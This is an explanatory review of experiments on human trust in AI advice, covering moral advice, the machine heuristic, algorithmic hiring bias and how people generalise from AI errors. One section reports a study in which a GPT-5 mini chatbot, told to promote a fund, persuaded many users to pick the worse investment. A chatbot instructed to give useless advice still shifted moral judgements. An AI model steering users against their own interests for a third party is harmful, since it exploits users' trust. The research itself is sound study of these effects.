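Myers and Everett also found that when people agreed with an AI's advice, they were less confident that they would agree with its advice next time than when the adviser was human. This suspicion has more to support it, since the models in the study Dolan describes tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the two questions were logically identical. If an adviser's answer depends on how someone words the question, one good answer is weaker evidence that the next will be good.

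### GPT-4 against the Ethicist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in "The Ethicist", a column in *The New York Times*. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 20 of these questions. One came from a man who had never told his spouse about a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. Another asked whether beachgoers can claim a spot by leaving their things there and going away.

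All 20 columns appeared after GPT-4's training had ended, so it could not have memorised Appiah's answers. The researchers gave it one of his other replies as a style example and had it write at about the same length. This kept style from revealing the source, but it also means that GPT-4 was imitating the expert it was compared with.

Three groups judged the answers without knowing who had written them: people recruited online, MBA students at the Wharton School, and a panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Some rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, and others saw both answers and picked the more useful one.

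| Raters | Average usefulness, Appiah | Average usefulness, GPT-4 | GPT-4 picked as more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited online | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 choices |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 choices |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 choices |

Accounts of this experiment give different figures for the preference for AI. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, report that raters picked GPT-4's answer in 57% of choices across all three groups (507 of 890). Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quotes 59.6%, which covers only the people recruited online. The counts in the 2023 paper put that group slightly higher, at 60.2%. When the researchers analysed each group separately, only the online group showed a clear preference for AI.

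The experts' verdict is much less certain than it looks, because only 11 of them compared answers in pairs. The published confidence interval is compatible with a typical expert picking GPT-4 anywhere from about 34% to 75% of the time. The experts found the AI's advice respectable, but the results don't establish that it was as good as Appiah's.

### Does seeing the advice change people's minds?

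Meincke and colleagues then tested whether people would accept such advice when they knew its source. They divided 642 people into three groups and showed each person five of the dilemmas. The first group saw no advice and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They preferred the human in 72.6% of cases. The second group read both answers, correctly labelled by source, and picked Appiah's as more useful in 53.2% of cases. The third group read the same answers without labels and picked Appiah's in 46.3%.

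The three groups contained different people, so the experiment didn't record anyone changing their mind, although Knowledge at Wharton describes the result as resistant participants becoming more accepting once they saw how good the AI's advice was. The first two groups also answered different questions, which Meincke and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2%. Someone can want to hear from a human and still find the AI's letter more useful, much as people chose human sympathy while rating the AI's replies higher.

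The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so comparing them better isolates the label effect. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, much less than readers might infer from the 72.6% figure.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, people favoured the AI less often after seeing its answer. These tended to be less emotional dilemmas, such as the question about the beach. Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. If people are right that AI's weakness is a lack of feeling, its advice should have disappointed them most on emotional subjects like infidelity, but here its weakness was vagueness.

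### Do people follow the advice anyway?

People's distrust of AI moral advice doesn't seem to stop it from influencing them. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment using a version of the trolley problem in which pushing one man off a footbridge would save five people on the tracks below. ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice, and participants read an answer from it either for or against the sacrifice. They found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice favoured it. Myers and Everett note that this was equally true whether participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a human.

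Few people ever face such a choice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. GPT-4o, a newer model, wrote advice to keep the promise and advice to break it, and the researchers attributed each text to either ChatGPT or a philosopher. The 189 participants then marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

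Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice, and labelling the adviser as an AI or a philosopher made no detectable difference. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100). The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the two advisers has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the AI could have been a good deal more or less persuasive than the philosopher without the study detecting it.

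In the second experiment, 490 people gave their answer to a dilemma, asked a chatbot for advice on other problems, and then saw its advice on the dilemma. For half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be useless. It told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated this version's advice far lower than the good version's, but its later advice on the dilemma changed their answers about as much.

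Someone calibrating their reliance would normally give less weight to an adviser with a record like that. But people may have been judging the arguments, which would be reasonable because a bad adviser can still make a good argument.

The third experiment, with 663 people, tested this explanation. The chatbot always recommended the selfish option. Some people saw sensible reasons for it, some saw absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price, and some saw only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons, but chance could explain the difference between these two shifts. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option.

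Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI advice as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. In *Justification optional*, Krügel and colleagues report similar results from an experiment with 1,269 people, who accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without, whether the adviser was a chatbot or a human. An earlier version of the paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), attributes the advice's influence to the dilemma rather than to the chatbot's skill at arguing. Someone torn between two bad options may welcome anything that helps them choose.

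People outside Britain and America also generally trust human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still shift their judgements toward an AI's advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found this pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries.

These experiments measured opinions about what someone should do. Leib and colleagues studied behaviour, using advice that encouraged dishonesty. People who knew the advice came from an AI behaved no differently from those who didn't, according to a summary by Rotterdam School of Management. Labelling moral advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect people from bad advice, even if it makes them think less of the adviser.

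### What makes moral advice good?

There are no agreed correct answers to moral questions about broken promises, so researchers need another way to judge whether people rely too much or too little on moral advice from AI.

The Wharton experiments measured perceived usefulness. Terwiesch and Meincke concede that raters may have taken "useful" to mean practical, compassionate or something else. A deeper problem is that moral advice is supposed to take account of people other than the one asking for it. The man with the trust fund might find it most useful to hear that he can keep his secret, but his rating would not reflect his spouse's view of that advice.

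Average ratings also favour advice that offends nobody. If half the raters give an answer 7 and half give it 1, it averages 4, less than a bland answer that everyone rates at 5. Appiah himself suggested to the researchers that the AI did well because it was persuasive and had found a "cultural average". An answer close to what most people already think is often sensible, but it can't correct a mistake that most people share.

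The experts on the Wharton panel answered the same question about usefulness as everyone else, so their ratings don't show whether they thought the advice was right. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, came closer to asking about correctness. People rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than the Ethicist's, but the raters were laypeople. Even a large panel of ethicists could do little to settle which advice is right on questions where ethicists disagree.

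Researchers can test whether moral advice is consistent without knowing which answers are right. Suppose they ask an AI 100 moral questions, each in two logically equivalent wordings, and it contradicts itself on 20 of them. One answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong. The true number could be higher, because consistent answers can also be wrong, as when an adviser always recommends lying. Human judgement is inconsistent too, as Krügel and colleagues point out, so researchers would have to give human advisers the same test before the results could justify preferring them to AI.

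Some people object to moral advice from a machine because they think it has no standing to judge, however good its answers are. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of advice on military decisions, one participant wrote that a robot adviser "does not know moral correctness". Others did not give the robot credit even when they agreed with it. Terwiesch partly shares this objection. He told Knowledge at Wharton that people want to hear from somebody who has suffered and loved, and asked how a computer "that has never been alive" could relate to that. Yet in their 2023 paper, he and Meincke argue that only the output should matter, and compare GPT-4 to the epidemiological models that guided policy during the Covid-19 pandemic without understanding death.

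The comparison works for advice that people can check. If an AI points out that the uncle has already turned down another laptop, that fact is a reason to keep the promise no matter who mentions it. Standing matters more when someone adopts a moral view purely on another's word. Landes and colleagues note that philosophers find this odd even when the adviser is human. If a person's only reason for thinking that eating meat is wrong is that a priest or professor said so, they haven't understood why it would be wrong and may not know what to do in a new case. None of these experiments can show whether an AI has standing, and Bigman and Gray's ratings show only whether people think it does.

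*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars would avoid the problem by having AI question people's assumptions and help them reflect, rather than give verdicts. An AI in that role would need no moral authority. But people would have to engage with its questions, and in the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, a recommendation alone was enough to change participants' answers.

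## Does believing that machines lack feelings and motives lead to too much trust?

Some people object to moral advice from a machine because it has never felt guilt. But people who see AI as driven by reason can draw a more flattering conclusion from the same belief that machines lack feelings. They can infer that a machine is unbiased because it has no favourites or grudges, has no reason to mislead anyone because it wants nothing, and avoids careless errors because it never gets bored.

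A machine without feelings or motives can still give biased or mistaken advice. Prejudice is only one cause of biased decisions, and a program that learns from biased records can reproduce the bias without disliking anyone. Even if a chatbot has no motives of its own, the company that runs it usually wants to sell something. And a machine that never gets tired can still make mistakes for other reasons.

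### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are accurate, objective and free of motives. The idea builds on work by the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar, who argued in 2008 that the source of a news article, such as an AI or a human author, can trigger rules of thumb that readers use to judge the article's quality (as described in Waddell, 2025, *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*).

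Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI*, distinguish a positive version of the heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, that machines can't make nuanced subjective judgements. Someone can hold both beliefs, and so might trust a machine to count votes but not to judge a poetry prize.

*Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a seven-item questionnaire that measures how strongly someone holds the belief. The researchers began with an open-ended survey of 270 people, tested possible items on 448 more, and confirmed the questionnaire's structure with another 411. They also identified six sets of words that indicate the heuristic when people use them to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Rigid" and "fair" may describe the same behaviour, since applying a rule without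 exceptions also prevents favouritism.

Some evidence suggests that the positive machine heuristic affects trust in AI on matters of fact. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, studied how 291 US adults responded to a human or an AI fact-checker. People trusted the fact-checker more when the interface triggered the heuristic more strongly.

People can trust a fact-checker without trusting it too much. To show that the heuristic makes people over-rely on language models for facts, sums or citations, researchers would have to include wrong answers and test whether people who believe more strongly that machines are accurate accept more of them. Neither the result from Liao and colleagues nor the studies of medical advice establish this. Physicians who gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one may have trusted the citation because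 a computer supplied it, or simply because it was a citation.

This possibility is worth testing because the belief that computers are accurate is common and fits language models badly. More Americans think AI is better than humans at factual knowledge than think it is worse, and Britons think chatbots are good at sums. The belief is sensible for a calculator, which follows a fixed procedure, but a language model generates text and can make up a reference that looks just like a real one.

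### When an algorithm discriminates

Amazon once developed a CV-screening program that marked down applicants for phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the program and has said it never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of experiments based on this case.

In the first two experiments, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had found that this was because either a human resources (HR) specialist or a self-learning algorithm systematically rated women lower than men at the first stage of hiring. The table shows participants' average ratings on a 100-point scale. The first three rows come from an experiment with 230 people and the last from one with 770.

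| Judgement | Algorithm | HR specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against women | 80.17 | 89.09 |
| Was objective | 51.04 | 25.45 |
| Was motivated by prejudice | 54.04 | 72.43 |
| Moral outrage at the discrimination | 61.10 | 73.40 |

Some of these differences are reasonable. An algorithm does rely on data, and it presumably doesn't dislike women as a sexist recruiter does. If outrage is a response to ill will, people have less reason to be outraged at an algorithm. But one of the questions behind the first row was whether the screener "treated men and women differently", and the two descriptions didn't differ on that.

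The algorithm's lower prejudice ratings statistically accounted for the lower outrage. To test whether seeming less prejudiced caused the lower outrage, Bigman and colleagues changed how prejudiced the algorithm seemed. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly and 4.96 when it came from a company founded by women that paid men and women equally, compared with 5.85 for a human who discriminated. But people may have been angry at the sexist company rather than the algorithm. In another experiment, describing the algorithm as humanlike made it seem more prejudiced (59.79 versus 46.42 out of 100) but didn't increase outrage.

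Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) also found that people, including members of stigmatised groups, are less likely to see gender or racial disparities as biased when they result from an algorithm's decisions, because they believe algorithms apply the same rules to everyone regardless of individual characteristics. Patients who worry that a medical AI will overlook what is particular to them hold much the same belief, which counts against the machine when people want individual attention but in its favour when they fear being singled out.

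Applying one rule to everyone doesn't guarantee a fair result. Bigman and colleagues give the example of a hiring algorithm that marks women down because they leave the company sooner. They may leave sooner because the company treats them badly, in which case the algorithm turns past mistreatment into a reason not to hire more women.

In seven studies, Jago and Laurin (2022) found that people tend to assume algorithms discriminate less than humans because they see algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. As a result, people were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they expected discrimination. This preference may be reasonable, since an applicant who has good reason to think a recruiter is prejudiced may be better off with a flawed program.

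However, Henning and Langenbach (2024) note that people often see automated legal decisions as less fair than human ones. In their own study of 4,250 people and three kinds of public decision, giving sufficiently individual reasons largely closed the gap. Bigman and colleagues found that, before hearing of any discrimination, people objected more to a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than to one that used a human (23.58 versus 11.42 out of 100). Once they heard about discrimination, their outrage rose to about the same level in both cases (64.50 versus 60.15, a difference that chance could explain).

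These findings are consistent if people judge fairness in two ways. They may think a machine's decision is unfair because nobody considered their circumstances, and still think the machine had nothing against them.

People's views of a machine also depend on what they compare it with. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study in which reminding people that human decisions can be biased made the use of AI seem less problematic. But people give machines the benefit of the doubt only up to a point. Sarial-Abi and colleagues (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, found that members of groups such as racial minorities respond more negatively to discriminatory algorithms that seem to sort people into social categories as humans do.

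### Why a faulty system may go unnoticed for longer

Bigman and colleagues told participants in their experiments about the discrimination. In practice, people usually see only a suspicious pattern, such as a shortlist with few women on it, and have to decide whether it is worth investigating. Their existing beliefs about the decision-maker then matter more.

Suppose someone is initially 40% sure that a recruiter is biased against women, but only 10% sure that an algorithm is. Each year, they see a gap between men and women that would occur in 80% of years if the recruiter or algorithm were biased and in 20% if it were fair. Each year's evidence therefore multiplies the odds of bias by four. After one year, this person is 73% sure that the recruiter is biased, but only 31% sure that the algorithm is. They become 64% sure about the algorithm after two years and 88% sure after three. If they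 complain once they are 70% sure, they will complain about the recruiter after one year and the algorithm after three.

Waiting two years longer would be sensible if algorithms really were biased that much less often. If they aren't, the lay theory leads people to wait too long, and the harm may be large. Bigman and colleagues point out that an algorithm could discriminate against thousands of applicants, compared with hundreds for a single hiring administrator.

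People who are sure that the algorithm is fair also have to explain the gap in some other way. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that seeing algorithms as unbiased led people to endorse the stereotypes that fuel discrimination, and made them less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory. If people conclude that women must be worse at the job, each new shortlist of men seems to confirm that the algorithm works. Bigman and colleagues didn't find this effect on stereotypes, but they tested for it with only one question. Their participants were no more likely to agree that men are statistically better at maths after reading about a discriminatory algorithm than after reading about a discriminatory human.

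Even after someone discovers the problem, there may be less pressure to fix it. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. But companies also get less credit when an algorithm improves matters. When people rated their praise and similar reactions to a company with an unusually good record on hiring women, they gave it 41.88 out of 100 if an algorithm was responsible and 50.83 if a human was.

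These findings suggest that faulty algorithms will go uncorrected for longer, but that is an inference from people's reactions to short descriptions. Real algorithms also leave records, which can make bias easier to find for anyone who has access and thinks to look.

### A chatbot with something to sell

A chatbot can serve someone's interests without having any of its own. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (University of Bayreuth, August 2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg ran an experiment to test whether such a chatbot could talk people into a bad investment.

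Participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. One charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 100 units a period, the first fund leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 units of each payment, before any gains or losses, and the second leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.18. For someone investing 50, the figures are 43.68 and 42.68, so the first fund is better. Because both funds track the same index, market movements do not change which one is better.

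Unlike many studies of financial advice, this experiment therefore has a right answer that doesn't depend on luck or on how much risk someone likes. The answer wasn't obvious, though, as only 63.7% of the 300 people who got no advice chose the better fund.

Other participants could exchange messages with an adviser before choosing. The adviser was either a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or a human on commission, and the researchers randomly chose which fund it would promote. Some people learned only that the chatbot was an AI adviser. Others learned that their bank provided it and that their choice of fund would affect the bonus of a participant playing the bank. The table shows how many people chose the better fund.

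| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no bank mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Layperson on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

When no bank was mentioned, the chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points if it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points if it promoted the worse one, compared with no advice. Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Greubel and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which chatbots steered people toward sponsored products, and disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

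People relied on the chatbot too much. Its recommendation was about as likely to be wrong as right, so it did not help people identify the better fund. Averaging the two columns, about 61% of people chose well with the first chatbot and 63% with the bank's chatbot, so they would have done at least as well by ignoring the advice. The harm was clearest among people who had invested enough to make the second fund the better choice. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose correctly, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the other fund.

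Participants who heard nothing about a bank had little reason to suspect a problem. When the researchers asked the same model to identify the better fund without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time, so trusting an AI with this question would normally be sensible. Trusting the bank's chatbot just as much is harder to justify, but the disclosure left out which choice would earn the bonus, so people couldn't tell whether the bank's interests conflicted with their own.

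People may have trusted the chatbot because they thought a machine couldn't have an agenda, but the researchers didn't measure whether people thought it was impartial, and other explanations fit the results. People also followed human advisers they knew to be on commission, though less often, so beliefs about machines can't be the only reason for following an adviser with a conflict of interest. Every human adviser's commission was disclosed, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure would have hurt a human more than it hurt the chatbot.

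The chatbots may also have argued better. GPT-5 mini rated the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9 without being told who the adviser was, and gave the chatbots an average of 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbots' lead in steering people from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, although the lead was still 6.3 points in an analysis that also adjusted for differences in language. A model might favour its own style of writing, but ratings by a different company's model gave similar results.

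Greubel and colleagues accept that people may have seen the AI as more objective or expert, and that their experiment can't separate the effect of this perception from the effect of the quality of the AI's arguments. Separating them would require attributing the same messages to different sources.

### When knowing less about AI makes it more appealing

Believing that machines have limits can also make people more interested in using them, for reasons that have little to do with impartiality. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually more open to using it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose those who knew more about AI.

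The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests in six of their seven studies. In one, 234 students read a sample of ChatGPT's writing and said how they would use such a tool for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in its work unchanged). Students who got five more of the 25 test questions right gave answers about 0.25 points lower on average. In another study, 401 people reported how often they had used various AI tools in the past six months, and those who knew less had used them more. This held after the researchers allowed for general knowledge, gender, enthusiasm for technology and desire for independence.

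Across 27 countries, people were also more positive about AI where fewer people had AI skills. Some of this reflects differences in development, since the relationship became about 40% weaker when the researchers allowed for income, education and life expectancy.

Tully and colleagues think the explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone might believe that picking jokes takes a sense of humour and that machines don't have one. If they then see the joke recommender pick jokes, they have to give up one of those beliefs. People who know how such a system works can give up the first. People who know less may credit the machine with a sense of humour, or just be amazed.

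Two of the studies support this explanation. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, those who knew less about AI were more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and this agreement statistically accounted for part of their greater preference for AI. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less also felt more awe. The researchers did not measure whether people thought the AI really had human traits.

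In the study that measured awe, the people who knew less were more receptive to AI even though they rated it as less capable than others did and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. This is a different problem from overestimating a machine's accuracy. If awe makes people use AI that they consider less capable, their use will not match how good they think it is, let alone how good it actually is.

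The effect depends on the task. In a study with 1,099 people and 26 tasks, the link between knowing less about AI and preferring it was weaker for tasks that seemed objective or less dependent on distinctly human traits. The last study, with 1,006 people, compared pairs of tasks from the same field. In news reporting, for example, some people considered an AI writing an opinionated editorial, and others considered it checking facts and sources. People who knew less about AI were more receptive to it for the tasks that seemed to need human traits, but less receptive for the others.

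On the seven-point scale, people who scored one standard deviation below average on the knowledge test were about 0.35 points more receptive to AI than average scorers for tasks that seemed to need human traits, and about 0.24 points less receptive for tasks that did not. The type of task had a much larger effect, with average scorers 1.17 points less receptive to AI when a task seemed to need human traits. People who know little about AI are therefore also reluctant to use it for tasks that seem to need human traits, but less so than people who know more.

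These studies don't show that low knowledge leads to over-reliance. The researchers measured people's preferences and reported use, not whether AI helped them, and a student who knows little about AI might gain a lot from using it. They also didn't change what anyone knew. Careless answers could also contribute to the pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and give middling answers about using AI, which look enthusiastic if most other people prefer a human. In most of the studies, the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

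People who say they know more about AI can be less outraged when it discriminates. Bigman and colleagues gave a version of their hiring scenario to 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, who also rated how much they knew about AI compared with the average Norwegian. Employees whose ratings were one standard deviation below the group's average were about equally outraged whether a human or an algorithm had discriminated against women. Those with average or high ratings were less outraged by the algorithm, even though the women it rejected had lost the same chance of a job. They may have understood better that an algorithm has no prejudiced motives.

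## What do people conclude when AI fails at something easy?

ChatGPT once passed an MBA course in operations management, but it also miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". This is confusing because any person who can pass the course can count letters. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the example to introduce human projection, the expectation that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI.

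Someone can believe that machines, unlike humans, lack feeling or judgement and still see them as too similar to humans, which is human projection. For example, a person may think of a chatbot as a cold calculating machine and still be shocked when it can't count.

### Why an easy mistake counts for so much

Dreyfuss and Raux propose a model in which people think of an AI as having a single level of ability, and expect it to succeed more often the higher its ability and the easier the task. In this model, success at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success at an easy one, and failure at an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure at a hard one. Examiners use similar models to score standardised tests, and the models work well for students.

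Projection comes in when people judge how difficult a task is for the AI:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

The weight λ runs from 0, where people correctly judge which tasks are hard for the AI, to 1, where they judge entirely by which tasks are hard for humans.

People can lose too much confidence in an AI that fails at an easy task if they wrongly assume that what is easy for humans is easy for the AI. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be able or weak. They expect an able system to pass an easy task 95% of the time and a weak system to pass it 60% of the time, so the failure rates are 5% and 40%. If the system fails, Bayes' rule lowers their belief that it is able from 50% to 5 ÷ (5 + 40), or 11%. But if a task's difficulty for humans has no bearing on the AI's performance, and able systems pass any task 80% of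 the time and weak ones 50%, the belief should fall only to 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or 29%.

The table adds a hard task, which the person expects an able system to pass 60% of the time and a weak one 10%.

| What the person sees | Belief that the system is able, with projection | Belief if human difficulty is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at an easy task | 11% | 29% |
| Failure at a hard task | 31% | 29% |
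| Success at an easy task | 61% | 62% |
| Success at a hard task | 86% | 62% |

The same assumption can lead to under-reliance or over-reliance, depending on which result the person sees. After seeing the system fail an easy task, someone who projects expects it to pass a hard task only 16% of the time, when the correct figure is 59%. They would therefore choose a human who passes 30% of hard tasks over the system. After seeing it pass a hard task, they expect it to pass an easy task 90% of the time, when the correct figure is 68%, and would choose it over a human who passes 80% of easy tasks.

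### Predicting ChatGPT's marks in mathematics

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans was irrelevant to an AI's performance. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international test of school mathematics. Adults recruited online got 67% right on average. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, and it failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

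The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's. On average, people expected ChatGPT to succeed 80% of the time, which was almost exactly right. But their predictions fell from about 90% on the problems people found easiest to about 65% on the hardest. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, the predicted success rate fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for a human. People therefore overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

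The slope for ChatGPT could be gentler even if people projected fully, because they may have thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than most people. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, predictions about humans had almost the same slope as predictions about ChatGPT.

After these predictions, participants in the ChatGPT group saw it pass or fail one problem and revised their prediction for another. As the model implies, an easy failure lowered expectations more than a hard one, but the reported difference works out to only about 5 percentage points for the problems used. A hard success raised expectations by about 13 points more than an easy success, so for this AI, impressive successes distorted expectations more than easy failures did.

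### Choosing between people and an AI

People might stop projecting once they have seen enough of an AI's results. In another experiment, participants went through 60 problems, chose a human or an AI for each, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. Humans got 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems right, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was a human for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

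For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. The other 58 saw an impersonal "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice (55%, compared with 73%).

Using the AI for everything was a fairly small mistake. At the stated success rates, the best choice leads to 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from using humans for everything. Giving up on the AI here would have lost more than three times as many correct answers as relying on it too widely.

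Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that people who project fully should never settle on using AI for only one of the two kinds of task. If AI beats humans at one, they conclude that it has more ability and must also beat humans at the other. Yet more than half of the Morgan group did split the work, so they had learned something that full projection would have kept them from learning.

The benefit of the black-box presentation is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. In an earlier sample of 309 people, who weren't told the school level of the problems, the presentation again reduced over-adoption, but people didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants had misjudged which problems humans found hard.

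### A chatbot that misunderstands parents

The researchers also studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey picks each reply from a set of answers that humans have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, it might explain where in the car to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

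In the experiment, 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying for one read five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. In one group, the useless answers were misunderstandings that a reasonable person might make. In the other, they were stranger misunderstandings that raters had judged equally useless. Both groups came to expect less accuracy from Dewey, but the drop was 80% larger in the group that saw the stranger answers.

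Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the strange answers, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. Those percentages amount to only about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in link choices is the stronger evidence.

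It is less clear that the people who avoided Dewey made a mistake. Users found most of its answers very useful, but the study didn't test whether strange misunderstandings are a worse sign of its quality than reasonable ones. The articles were also free and good, so people who chose them instead may have lost little. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call human projection an error. For a user who knows little about an AI, human performance may be the best available guide to what the AI can do.

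### Do easy mistakes always put people off?

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference between easy and hard mistakes in how much they reduced use of an AI, although the researchers had expected easy mistakes to reduce it more. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

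The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But easy failures lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than hard ones did. They also lowered bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, at least when the tool had failed five times.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with an AI that fails in unhuman ways if they can see the pattern. Nobody is confused that a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. In the experiment, failures on all the simplest diagrams were presumably as easy to notice as failures on all the most complex ones. The comparison also averaged bids over new diagrams of varying difficulty, so it could have missed people who learned to bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones.

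The number of failures had a small effect on bids, which averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The tool's success rate fell by 40 percentage points between the first group and the last. That drop would be worth 20 cents to someone who took the rate at face value and didn't mind risk, but bids fell by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had reason to treat the demonstrations as only a rough guide.

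### What carries over from one question to another?

People draw conclusions from only some of what an AI gets right or wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

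The researchers then concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task and trained a program to predict when people would revise their estimates. Across random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that people would probably change their expectations about a complex chemistry question after a wrong answer to a basic question about colour, but would change them little after a right answer. Human projection explains this well, since people see failing an easy test as stronger evidence of ability than passing it.

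Vafa and colleagues point out that such generalisations can make a more capable model give worse results in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People might use the first model only for arithmetic, which it always gets right. But they might see the second solve a multivariable problem and trust it with all three subjects. If they ask it equal numbers of each kind of question, it will be wrong a third of the time.

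They found some evidence of this in eight models, all now obsolete. When they assumed that people would use a model they thought had at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4's performance matched people's expectations best. When they raised the threshold to 99%, GPT-4 came last, apparently because its abilities led people to expect too much. But the scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and relied on the program's predictions of what people would believe.

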